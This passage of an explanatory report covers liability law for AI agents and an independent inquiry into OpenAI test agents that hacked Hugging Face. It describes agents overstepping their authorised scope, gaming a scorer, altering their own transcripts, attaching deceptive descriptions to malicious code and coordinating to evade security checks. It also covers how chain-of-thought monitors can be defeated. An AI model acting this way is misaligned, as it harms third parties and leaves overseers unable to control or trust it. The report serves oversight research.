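That analysis works through a negligence claim against an invented company that makes software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company does not test how the software handles construction zones. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its conduct fell below a reasonable standard, that this failure caused a foreseeable injury, and that the injury led to losses. Nobody has to explain the software's internal reasoning. But if the company had run every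 sensible test, the claim would probably fail, however bad the injury.

An intentional wrong is the only claim in the table that normally depends on motive, and the motive must be a person's. If the software firm had secretly told its agent to provoke disputes, the customer could rely on the firm's intent. If the agent had instead acquired that aim by accident in training, there might be no human intent to find.

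Motive could also matter under employer's liability. An employer is not usually liable for an employee's conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes. Arbel and colleagues cite a California hospital that was not held liable in this way for an employee's sexual assault. If courts treated AI agents as employees, the shop could argue in its defence that its agent was pursuing a hidden goal of its own. The approach in *Moffatt* avoids this problem because a website has no private purposes. Even under employment rules, the shop could be liable for choosing or supervising the agent badly.

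### California's ban on blaming the AI

A company might also argue that it did not cause the harm because its agent's independent decision broke the chain of causation. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, ruled out this argument before any court had tested it. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the invoice case, this would apply to the model's developer, the software firm and the shop. MJ Rathbun's operator could not use that defence in California either, though someone would have to find the operator first.

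AB 316 does not make anyone liable who would not otherwise be. The customer must still prove every part of the claim, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text largely resolves this concern, because the Senate amended the bill to expressly preserve other defences.

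Those amendments also make it unclear how much the ban achieves. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. With an unpredictable system, the same evidence may support both arguments, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. The legislature's analysis says the bill "seeks to foreclose" the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the statute allows evidence about foreseeability.

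### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, avoids much of this difficulty because it does not require proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Software, including an AI system used over the internet, counts as a product, and its developer counts as the manufacturer.

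A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

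The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Since that could mean explaining the inside of a language model, the directive eases the burden in three ways:

1. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For an agent, this could include the transcript.
2. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
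3. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage.

The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions. Even so, they give a victim much better access to an agent's records than Shambaugh had.

However, the directive covers only some victims and some losses. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. The losses covered are death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. A family could claim for photographs that an agent deleted, unless they could restore them free of charge. The customer who lost a promotion could not claim under the directive for purely financial loss, although other national laws might allow a claim.

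Free and open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. That would probably protect volunteers who publish an agent framework. A company that builds the same framework into a paid product becomes liable for its defects.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. The defence could matter a great deal in cases involving hidden goals, because a developer might argue that no existing test could have found the goal, though that argument will weaken as tests improve.

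### Logging duties that start in 2027

A court cannot make a company disclose evidence that the company doesn't have. Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, addresses this by requiring "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

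These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems put on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

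The delay weakens the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. The AI Act's logging requirement in Article 12 will not apply until about a year after the directive does, so until then a claimant will have to look for a logging duty in other laws.

Six months may also be too short. In the earlier example of a lender's retired agent, the rejected applicant's lawyer asked for the reasons for the rejection two years later. The AI Act requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, so the lender might have had to keep its logs for longer, but the six-month minimum alone would have allowed it to delete them before the lawyer asked.

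Many agents will fall outside the duty. Chasing unpaid invoices and contributing to open-source software are not obviously high-risk uses, and OpenAI's test agents were not a product on sale. Anyone harmed by an agent outside the duty will still depend on whatever records the operator chose to keep.

### Regulators' inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Regulators can demand records without waiting for a victim to sue. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

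The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power suits a case about whether a company misled its customers about safety, but it is less suited to deciding what a company owes an outsider whose servers its agents broke into.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters relayed. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act would apply to an agent that a company sells but might not apply to one that escapes before release, even if that one is more dangerous.

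The July regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to provide access to the AI systems it supervises directly, explain those systems and preserve data. The office can inspect the companies' premises too. Preservation orders are especially useful for tracing agents, since companies may otherwise delete logs within weeks. But any fines go into the EU's general budget, so a victim who wants compensation still has to bring a separate claim.

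### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers think missing evidence is not the only problem. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that it can be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does, because people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control to affect it. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in advance, so they can be held responsible for a bad design. But a learning machine changes with experience, and nobody can read its rules in the numbers that encode them, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.

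The argument is strongest when everyone has been careful. Suppose the software firm tested its invoice agent thoroughly, the shop gave it sensible instructions and the clerk filed every note correctly, but the agent still invented a fraud investigation. A more diligent engineer would have done no better. Blaming any of these people just because nobody else is available would be scapegoating. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society was left with a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas could not close.

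In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when it is unclear who is responsible for an automated system's failure, the blame often falls wrongly on the human nearest to it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation, and they received much of the later criticism.

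The same could easily happen with agents. An employee who must approve 300 actions a day cannot examine them properly, but will be named as the approver of any that goes wrong. Adam Schiavi's proposal for a "human-of-record" behind every agent carries this risk too, if companies give the title to junior staff with no real power over the design or budget.

The best reply is that the law can make someone pay without finding that they did wrong. The Product Liability Directive rests on this idea, and its recitals describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. On this view, the manufacturer should pay even if Matthias is right that it could not predict the agent's behaviour, because it chose to sell an unpredictable product and profits from it. It can also spread the cost across all its customers, which a single victim cannot do. This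 partly answers Elish as well, because the company pays instead of the employee who clicked "approve".

This answer works well for compensation but poorly for blame, because a victim may want someone to admit a wrong and serious crimes usually require proof of a guilty mind. The rules in force also close less of the gap than the principle suggests. The directive does not cover the customer's lost promotion, and its defence for undiscoverable defects revives a version of Matthias's argument for the least predictable products.

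### Thin identity, thick identity and companies run by AI

All these rules put pressure on people and companies. Arbel and colleagues argue that this will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. They compare it to a legal system in which only Wal-Mart can be liable for a murder committed by one of its employees. The company cannot watch every employee all the time, whereas the employee can decide not to commit the murder. They think the law will also need a way to penalise AI agents directly.

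That requires "thick" identity, a way of deciding which AI entities count as one lasting agent. "Thin" identity, the link to a responsible human, was simple to establish in the Hugging Face intrusion once OpenAI had checked its records. Thick identity would have been far harder to establish, since the 1,200 or so agents on the message board might count as one agent, one per model, or 1,200.

Arbel and colleagues argue that legal responsibility for an agent's actions depends on which agents shared goals, which outsiders can't easily observe. Two copies of an agent may behave alike for different reasons. An agent may also change its model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original remains.

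Their proposal is a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it.
2. An AI manager receives a secret key, with which it can sign contracts and spend the A-corp's money. It can issue limited permissions to other AI systems.
3. Any action signed with a valid key or permission counts as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot plead that a helper exceeded its authority.
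4. A victim can sue the A-corp and take its assets. The owners can lose what they invested, and more if a court finds fraud or inadequate funding.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from this arrangement without anyone inspecting the AI systems' goals. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything. A manager that shares its key with an AI pursuing different goals risks losing both, so it has reason to share control only with systems whose goals match its own. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and disappear. Those that survive should each behave like a single agent that avoids breaking the law because damages are expensive.

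Their proposals for thin identity are practical, since company registers and digital signatures already exist, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by software rules. Voluntary registration would miss the worst operators, so Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public and require businesses to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it. Under such a rule, GitHub might have had to turn MJ Rathbun away.

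The case for thick identity is more speculative. It assumes that AI systems will act like prudent owners with long-term plans, but an agent whose task ends in an hour may have no reason to protect the A-corp's bank balance next month. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. This shows that models can respond to incentives in a described scenario, but not that they would protect a company's assets for years. An A-corp could also have coherent goals that its owner knew nothing about.

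In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering legal personhood for some robots, which would have the status of "electronic persons." An A-corp would have property to lose and a human owner on record, which partly meets Schiavi's objection that personhood would give humans an official excuse.

Limited liability could still let owners avoid paying for some of the harm their agents cause. An owner could put £500 into an A-corp that then causes £50,000 of damage. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be quick to pursue the owner's personal assets in such cases, and they are open to unlimited liability if experience supports it. Compulsory insurance would be simpler for victims, who would not have to prove that the A-corp had too little money.

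### When the responsible party is missing or cannot pay

Legislators can sometimes deal with a missing defendant by making someone else liable. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim who cannot identify a manufacturer or other responsible business in the EU can ask the distributor to name one. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace that appears to be the seller. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. If several businesses are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, which helps if one is bankrupt.

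This works for products that pass through a chain of businesses, but it would do little about an anonymous person who downloads free software and runs it at home. There may be no distributor to ask, and the harm may come from the operator's instructions rather than a defect in the software.

The chance of escaping liability also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose an agent will cause £50,000 of damage unless its operator spends £8,000 on safeguards. An operator certain to be held liable has good reason to buy them. If victims can trace the operator only one time in ten, the expected cost of doing nothing falls to £5,000, which is less than the price of the safeguards. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding ten times the damage whenever an operator is traced, but few individuals could pay £500,000. An operator with only £3,000 to lose would have little financial reason to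 buy the safeguards even if victims could trace every operator.

Compensation funds can help victims when nobody is liable or the liable business is insolvent. The directive allows member states to use or create funds for these cases, preferably without public money. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Model vendors and companies that sell agents could pay into a similar fund for AI agents. But careful companies would then be paying for the damage that anonymous operators cause, and a payment from the fund would not stop an agent that was still running.

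## The METR inquiry into why the Hugging Face agents acted

OpenAI's admission in July 2026 settled who was accountable for the Hugging Face intrusion but did not explain why the agents had attacked the company. OpenAI then let three outsiders read the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, knew the attack was outside their task, and tended to help one another. The inquiry is a good test of whether outsiders can establish agents' motives, because the investigators had far more evidence than a victim such as Scott Shambaugh could expect to get.

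### What OpenAI let the investigators see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and took part as a contractor. OpenAI first offered them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought and on a copy of the agents' message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and trust OpenAI to select it.

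The selection of transcripts made a big difference to the inquiry. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They suspected gaps, so they sampled board messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter. It then supplied the transcripts of nearly every agent that had used the board. The investigators discovered that agents had altered some of the entries only after they had this larger set. A report written after the planned two days would have been based on a minority of the relevant activity.

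OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were also out of scope. The investigators could therefore examine what the agents were trying to do in July, but not whether they were likely to do something similar again.

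OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It also limited the investigators to thirty word-for-word excerpts from the chains of thought, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues say they flagged every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

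### Why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

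The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate and searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer they expected.

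From outside, the attack looked more like simple theft, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the inquiry, describes the goal as stealing test solutions. To check this, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every reason they gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
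|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Although 97 of the 100 agents were looking for the scorer, 89 of the 100 were also looking for solutions or other agents' records, so the result is less decisive than the 97 suggests. When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's record to see how it had been scored. They did not have time to check the model's classifications carefully.

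The behaviour of one agent, which coordinated much of the cheating research, also suggests that the scorer was the main aim. The agent hoped that Hugging Face's network was connected to the machines running the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it had sent to look found no connection. This fits the view that Hugging Face was only a way to reach the scorer, but the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

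### What the agents knew, and whom they helped

The participation figures are the inquiry's best-supported findings. A text search of the transcripts found that about 1,200 agents used the message board. A model then classified about 700 of them as having joined the attack, based on the transcripts. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

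The agents' chains of thought provide evidence that they knew they were exceeding their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found many similar statements, and no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. But they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so they showed that such awareness was common but did not establish that all 700 agents had it.

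Some agents also refused to do certain things, which would make little sense if they had thought everything was allowed. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third had found someone's email credentials and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), even though it had found the Hugging Face credentials itself and posted them for everyone to use.

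These misgivings rarely stopped an agent for long. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some said it was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board.

The agents' willingness to help one another is clearest in actions that put their own success at risk. Some left behind a script that would send information about the scorer to the board after their own run had finished. They could not benefit from the results, and a faulty script could have made them fail. Others deliberately crashed the program they were supposed to break into, to see what would happen.

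Many of these volunteers had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have and believed they would fail anyway, so they had less to lose than it seems. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others gave in to pressure from agents assigned to recruit them. The agent that first suggested the scripts removed its own script minutes before submitting its work, because it thought the risk to its score was too high. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain much of their helpfulness, but the agreed scope of the inquiry did not allow the investigators to pursue it.

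The agents wrote about these motives freely in their chains of thought, so investigators could find them by reading the transcripts. However, the agents did not report them to anyone at OpenAI, and nobody there was reading the transcripts at the time. The investigators found little reasoning about deceiving people. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious code they submitted to Hugging Face. Agents thought much more often about getting past automated security checks.

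### Altered and missing records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had altered. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. But the model that searched for them missed some known cases, and a skilful alteration would be harder to spot. The altered transcripts seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed reached its monitors' logs, although the investigators and OpenAI may be referring to different logs.

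The alterations matter more for establishing what the agents did than why, because they affected the record of actions and results. The agents showed almost no interest in changing their written reasoning, and a search for attempts to mislead the scorer through the chain of thought found none. When the agents explained why they wanted to alter a record, the reason was always to fool the scorer.

Some activity was also missing. To estimate how much, the investigators sampled 100 messages from the full board and looked for their origins in the final set of transcripts. They matched 93 to the exact action that had produced them and another six to a particular agent, leaving one unmatched. They concluded that the transcripts covered nearly all the relevant agents but only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts had short gaps, and some stopped early. A large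 share of the agents shut down together in the early hours of 12 July, so it is unclear how they would have used what they had learned. The investigators could not establish why those agents shut down.

The copy of the message board may be incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. They could have deleted messages, but the investigators saw only failed attempts at deletion and little reason for agents to try.

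None of these gaps seems large enough to overturn the main findings. Even if one agent in ten had a different, hidden motive, most would still have been interested in the scorer. But the inquiry could easily have missed a rare motive, which might be the most dangerous one.

### Using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate its own copies

The inquiry's biggest weakness is that an AI model did most of the reading. Three people had six days to go through a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

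These analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint on X that their output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

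Bias is a bigger concern than ordinary error in an inquiry into motives. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent reported this without making clear that the submission was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

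Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. The model had just taken part in a large collaboration that it knew was against the rules, and reading about that collaboration might have encouraged it to protect the other agents. Even without intending to deceive, a model that shares the agents' assumptions may find their excuses reasonable and leave them out of its report.

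The bias would affect some findings more than others. A text search can confirm that an agent used the board without relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much more vulnerable to bias, because it depends on the model recognising deception, which it failed to do properly in the case of the malicious code. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but their analysis agents had chosen most of them. It would have helped to have a model from another company repeat the classifications, and to have people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

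### The experiment that nobody could run

A claim about an agent's motive implies something about how it would have acted in different circumstances. If the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, then agents that knew it checked only the flag should have left Hugging Face alone. If they had attacked anyway, their chains of thought would have been a poor guide to their motives. A fairly simple experiment could have tested whether the written reasoning was reliable in this case, though whether it is reliable in general is a separate question.

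Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment on the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was cautious, but it also removed the best means of finding out why the model had attacked another company. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but results from it might not apply to the research model.

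### Dividing a collective act among its members

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to trace to a single agent. The agent that started the message board suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. An agent called 38148c found some, and the next day it discovered how to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent confirmed that the method worked and shared it, and within hours hundreds of agents had joined in. That afternoon a fourth agent, JAN183411, ran its own code on the servers and began assigning work to others.

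Researchers have tried to automate this kind of attribution for much simpler failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset built from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the earliest step in each failed task that, if corrected, would have allowed the task to succeed. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

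Later work has improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model propose a correction and reason through what would have followed. It found the right step for about 47% of failures in the dataset's automatically generated systems and 29% in its hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) creates training examples by changing a step and rerunning the system. These experiments used models that are now old, and today's would probably do better. But rerunning the July attack would have required the research model and far more computing power than rerunning a short failed task.

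The deeper problem, which better models would not solve, is that the attack may not have had a decisive step. Several agents were looking for Hugging Face credentials, so another might well have found some if 38148c had never run. Agents set up two separate message boards within about five hours, and the agent that set up the second did not know about the first. Two agents also separately came up with the idea of personal mailboxes. If removing any one agent would probably have made no difference, a search for the decisive agent would clear all of them.

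Looking at what the agents had in common is more useful. Nearly all ran on the same model, they were taking the same test, many had impossible tasks, and they could all reach the same board. OpenAI could change any of these conditions, whereas retraining or deleting 38148c alone would achieve nothing.

Tracing actions to individual agents can still show which agents organised the work. One agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Stopping that agent early might have slowed the others, although it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

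The agents themselves had trouble telling who had sent a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unintended action. Some agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 of them posted keys that day, and they signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

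### How far the agents followed one another

An agent's motive may also come partly from the agents around it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often joined whatever work was under way without much thought about whether it would help with their own task.

The timing of the attack fits this explanation. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the Hugging Face attack before 38148c's method for reading files was confirmed, and more than 90% took part afterwards. But the jump could also have happened because the method made the attack much more promising, which gave each agent a new reason to join whether or not others did. Many of the agents had also started trying to cheat before they found the board, so they did not get the idea from it.

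The table of motives could understate the influence of the group, because its count of 21 agents that joined to help others includes only those that mentioned this motive in their transcripts. An agent that follows its peers may write only about the scorer, much as a person who copies a friend's investment may talk only about the expected return.

### Calls for root-cause investigations

In late July, before the inquiry began, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log agents' misbehaviour and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst cases, The Decoder reports. The researchers would establish the motives behind the behaviour, which training had reinforced it, and whether the company's planned remedy would work.

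To do this, investigators would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, search the training data for similar incidents and interview staff. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model differs. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The August team had six days, with transcripts and interviews but no access to the main model or the training data.

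METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment, inventing results or hiding what they had done. This count doesn't show how often such incidents occur, and it probably depends on what the companies noticed. But the incidents make it harder to dismiss the July attack as a one-off caused by a single badly designed test.

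### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn, both companies agreed to let outsiders work inside them for longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it will show the evidence to evaluators who can publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights.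 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's work is the most relevant to hidden motives. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The August inquiry had to leave out the question about training.

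The other assessments are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

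Critics say OpenAI has not kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give assessors "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

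The criticism of access is fair, but Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the August inquiry. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its case. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

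That last rule could matter a great deal to an inquiry into motives. One of the more important clues in August was the researcher's remark that training had taught agents to collaborate. Under Apollo's terms, the assessors would have to get OpenAI to confirm such a remark or find evidence for it in the training data. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, the assessors could at least report the refusal.

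## Written reasoning as evidence of an agent's motives

The METR inquiry based most of its conclusions about the Hugging Face agents' motives on their chains of thought, where the agents wrote openly about cheating. Other agents may not leave such a clear record. Whether they do depends on why models write down their reasoning, and the newest models have much less need to write it down than models from a year ago did.

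### Why a model may have to write its reasoning down

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, information passes once through a fixed number of layers, from the first to the last. A long piece of reasoning may need more successive steps than there are layers. The model then has to write an intermediate result as text, which enters at the first layer when the model produces the next token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this text as the model's working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

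In a position paper, about 40 researchers from the main AI companies, universities and nonprofits argue that serious harms such as sabotage usually take planning. They conclude that if a model can't plan without writing, and it writes in ordinary language, someone who reads the text has a good chance of noticing the plan.

A model's chain of thought can also be more candid than its answers. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so training does not directly push it to make its reasoning look good. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating in tests.

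Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to reason in writing from the tendency to do it. Many models write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. Monitors can still catch misbehaviour by reading it, but the tendency can disappear without the model performing any worse on those tasks.

Even when a task requires written reasoning, the incriminating part might be short enough for the model to work out without writing it down. Some harmful acts also take very little thought. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to plan for days, but the furniture shop's invoice agent could have made up a fraud investigation in a single sentence. The argument from working memory is therefore much stronger for the Hugging Face attack than for the invoice email or MJ Rathbun's blog post.

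### How training can make the text less informative

Korbak and colleagues call readable reasoning a fragile opportunity because it depends on how developers currently train models. The most obvious way to lose that opportunity is to grade the reasoning itself during training.

Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task scores 0.4 points on average, because it often fails, while cheating scores 1. The developer then subtracts 0.8 whenever a monitor finds cheating in the chain of thought. Cheating openly now scores 0.2, less than honest work. But cheating without writing about it still scores 1, so training favours it most.

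OpenAI observed this effect in an experiment in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. An older model, GPT-4o, read a stronger model's reasoning during training and found many cheats. In one, the stronger model made a function return "true" because the tests checked only that the function finished. When the researchers penalised thoughts about cheating, the stronger model learned to leave its intentions out of the text and kept cheating.

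Developers can also put pressure on a model's written reasoning without intending to. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several causes, including accidentally showing the chain of thought to the grader. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers sound innocent may affect the reasoning too. Even careful use of a monitor creates some pressure. If developers read the reasoning to find cheats and then fix the tasks that allowed them, the cheats that remain are the ones models don't write about.

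### Unwritten, misleading and unread reasoning

An investigator who relies on a chain of thought can be let down in three ways:

- **The model doesn't write its reasoning.** GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can solve hard competition maths problems without writing any steps.
- **The text misstates the real cause.** A model picks an answer because someone planted a clue, then gives an argument from biology for it.
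- **Nobody reads the text.** An OpenAI agent wrote in July that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token, and no one at the company saw this until after the break-in.

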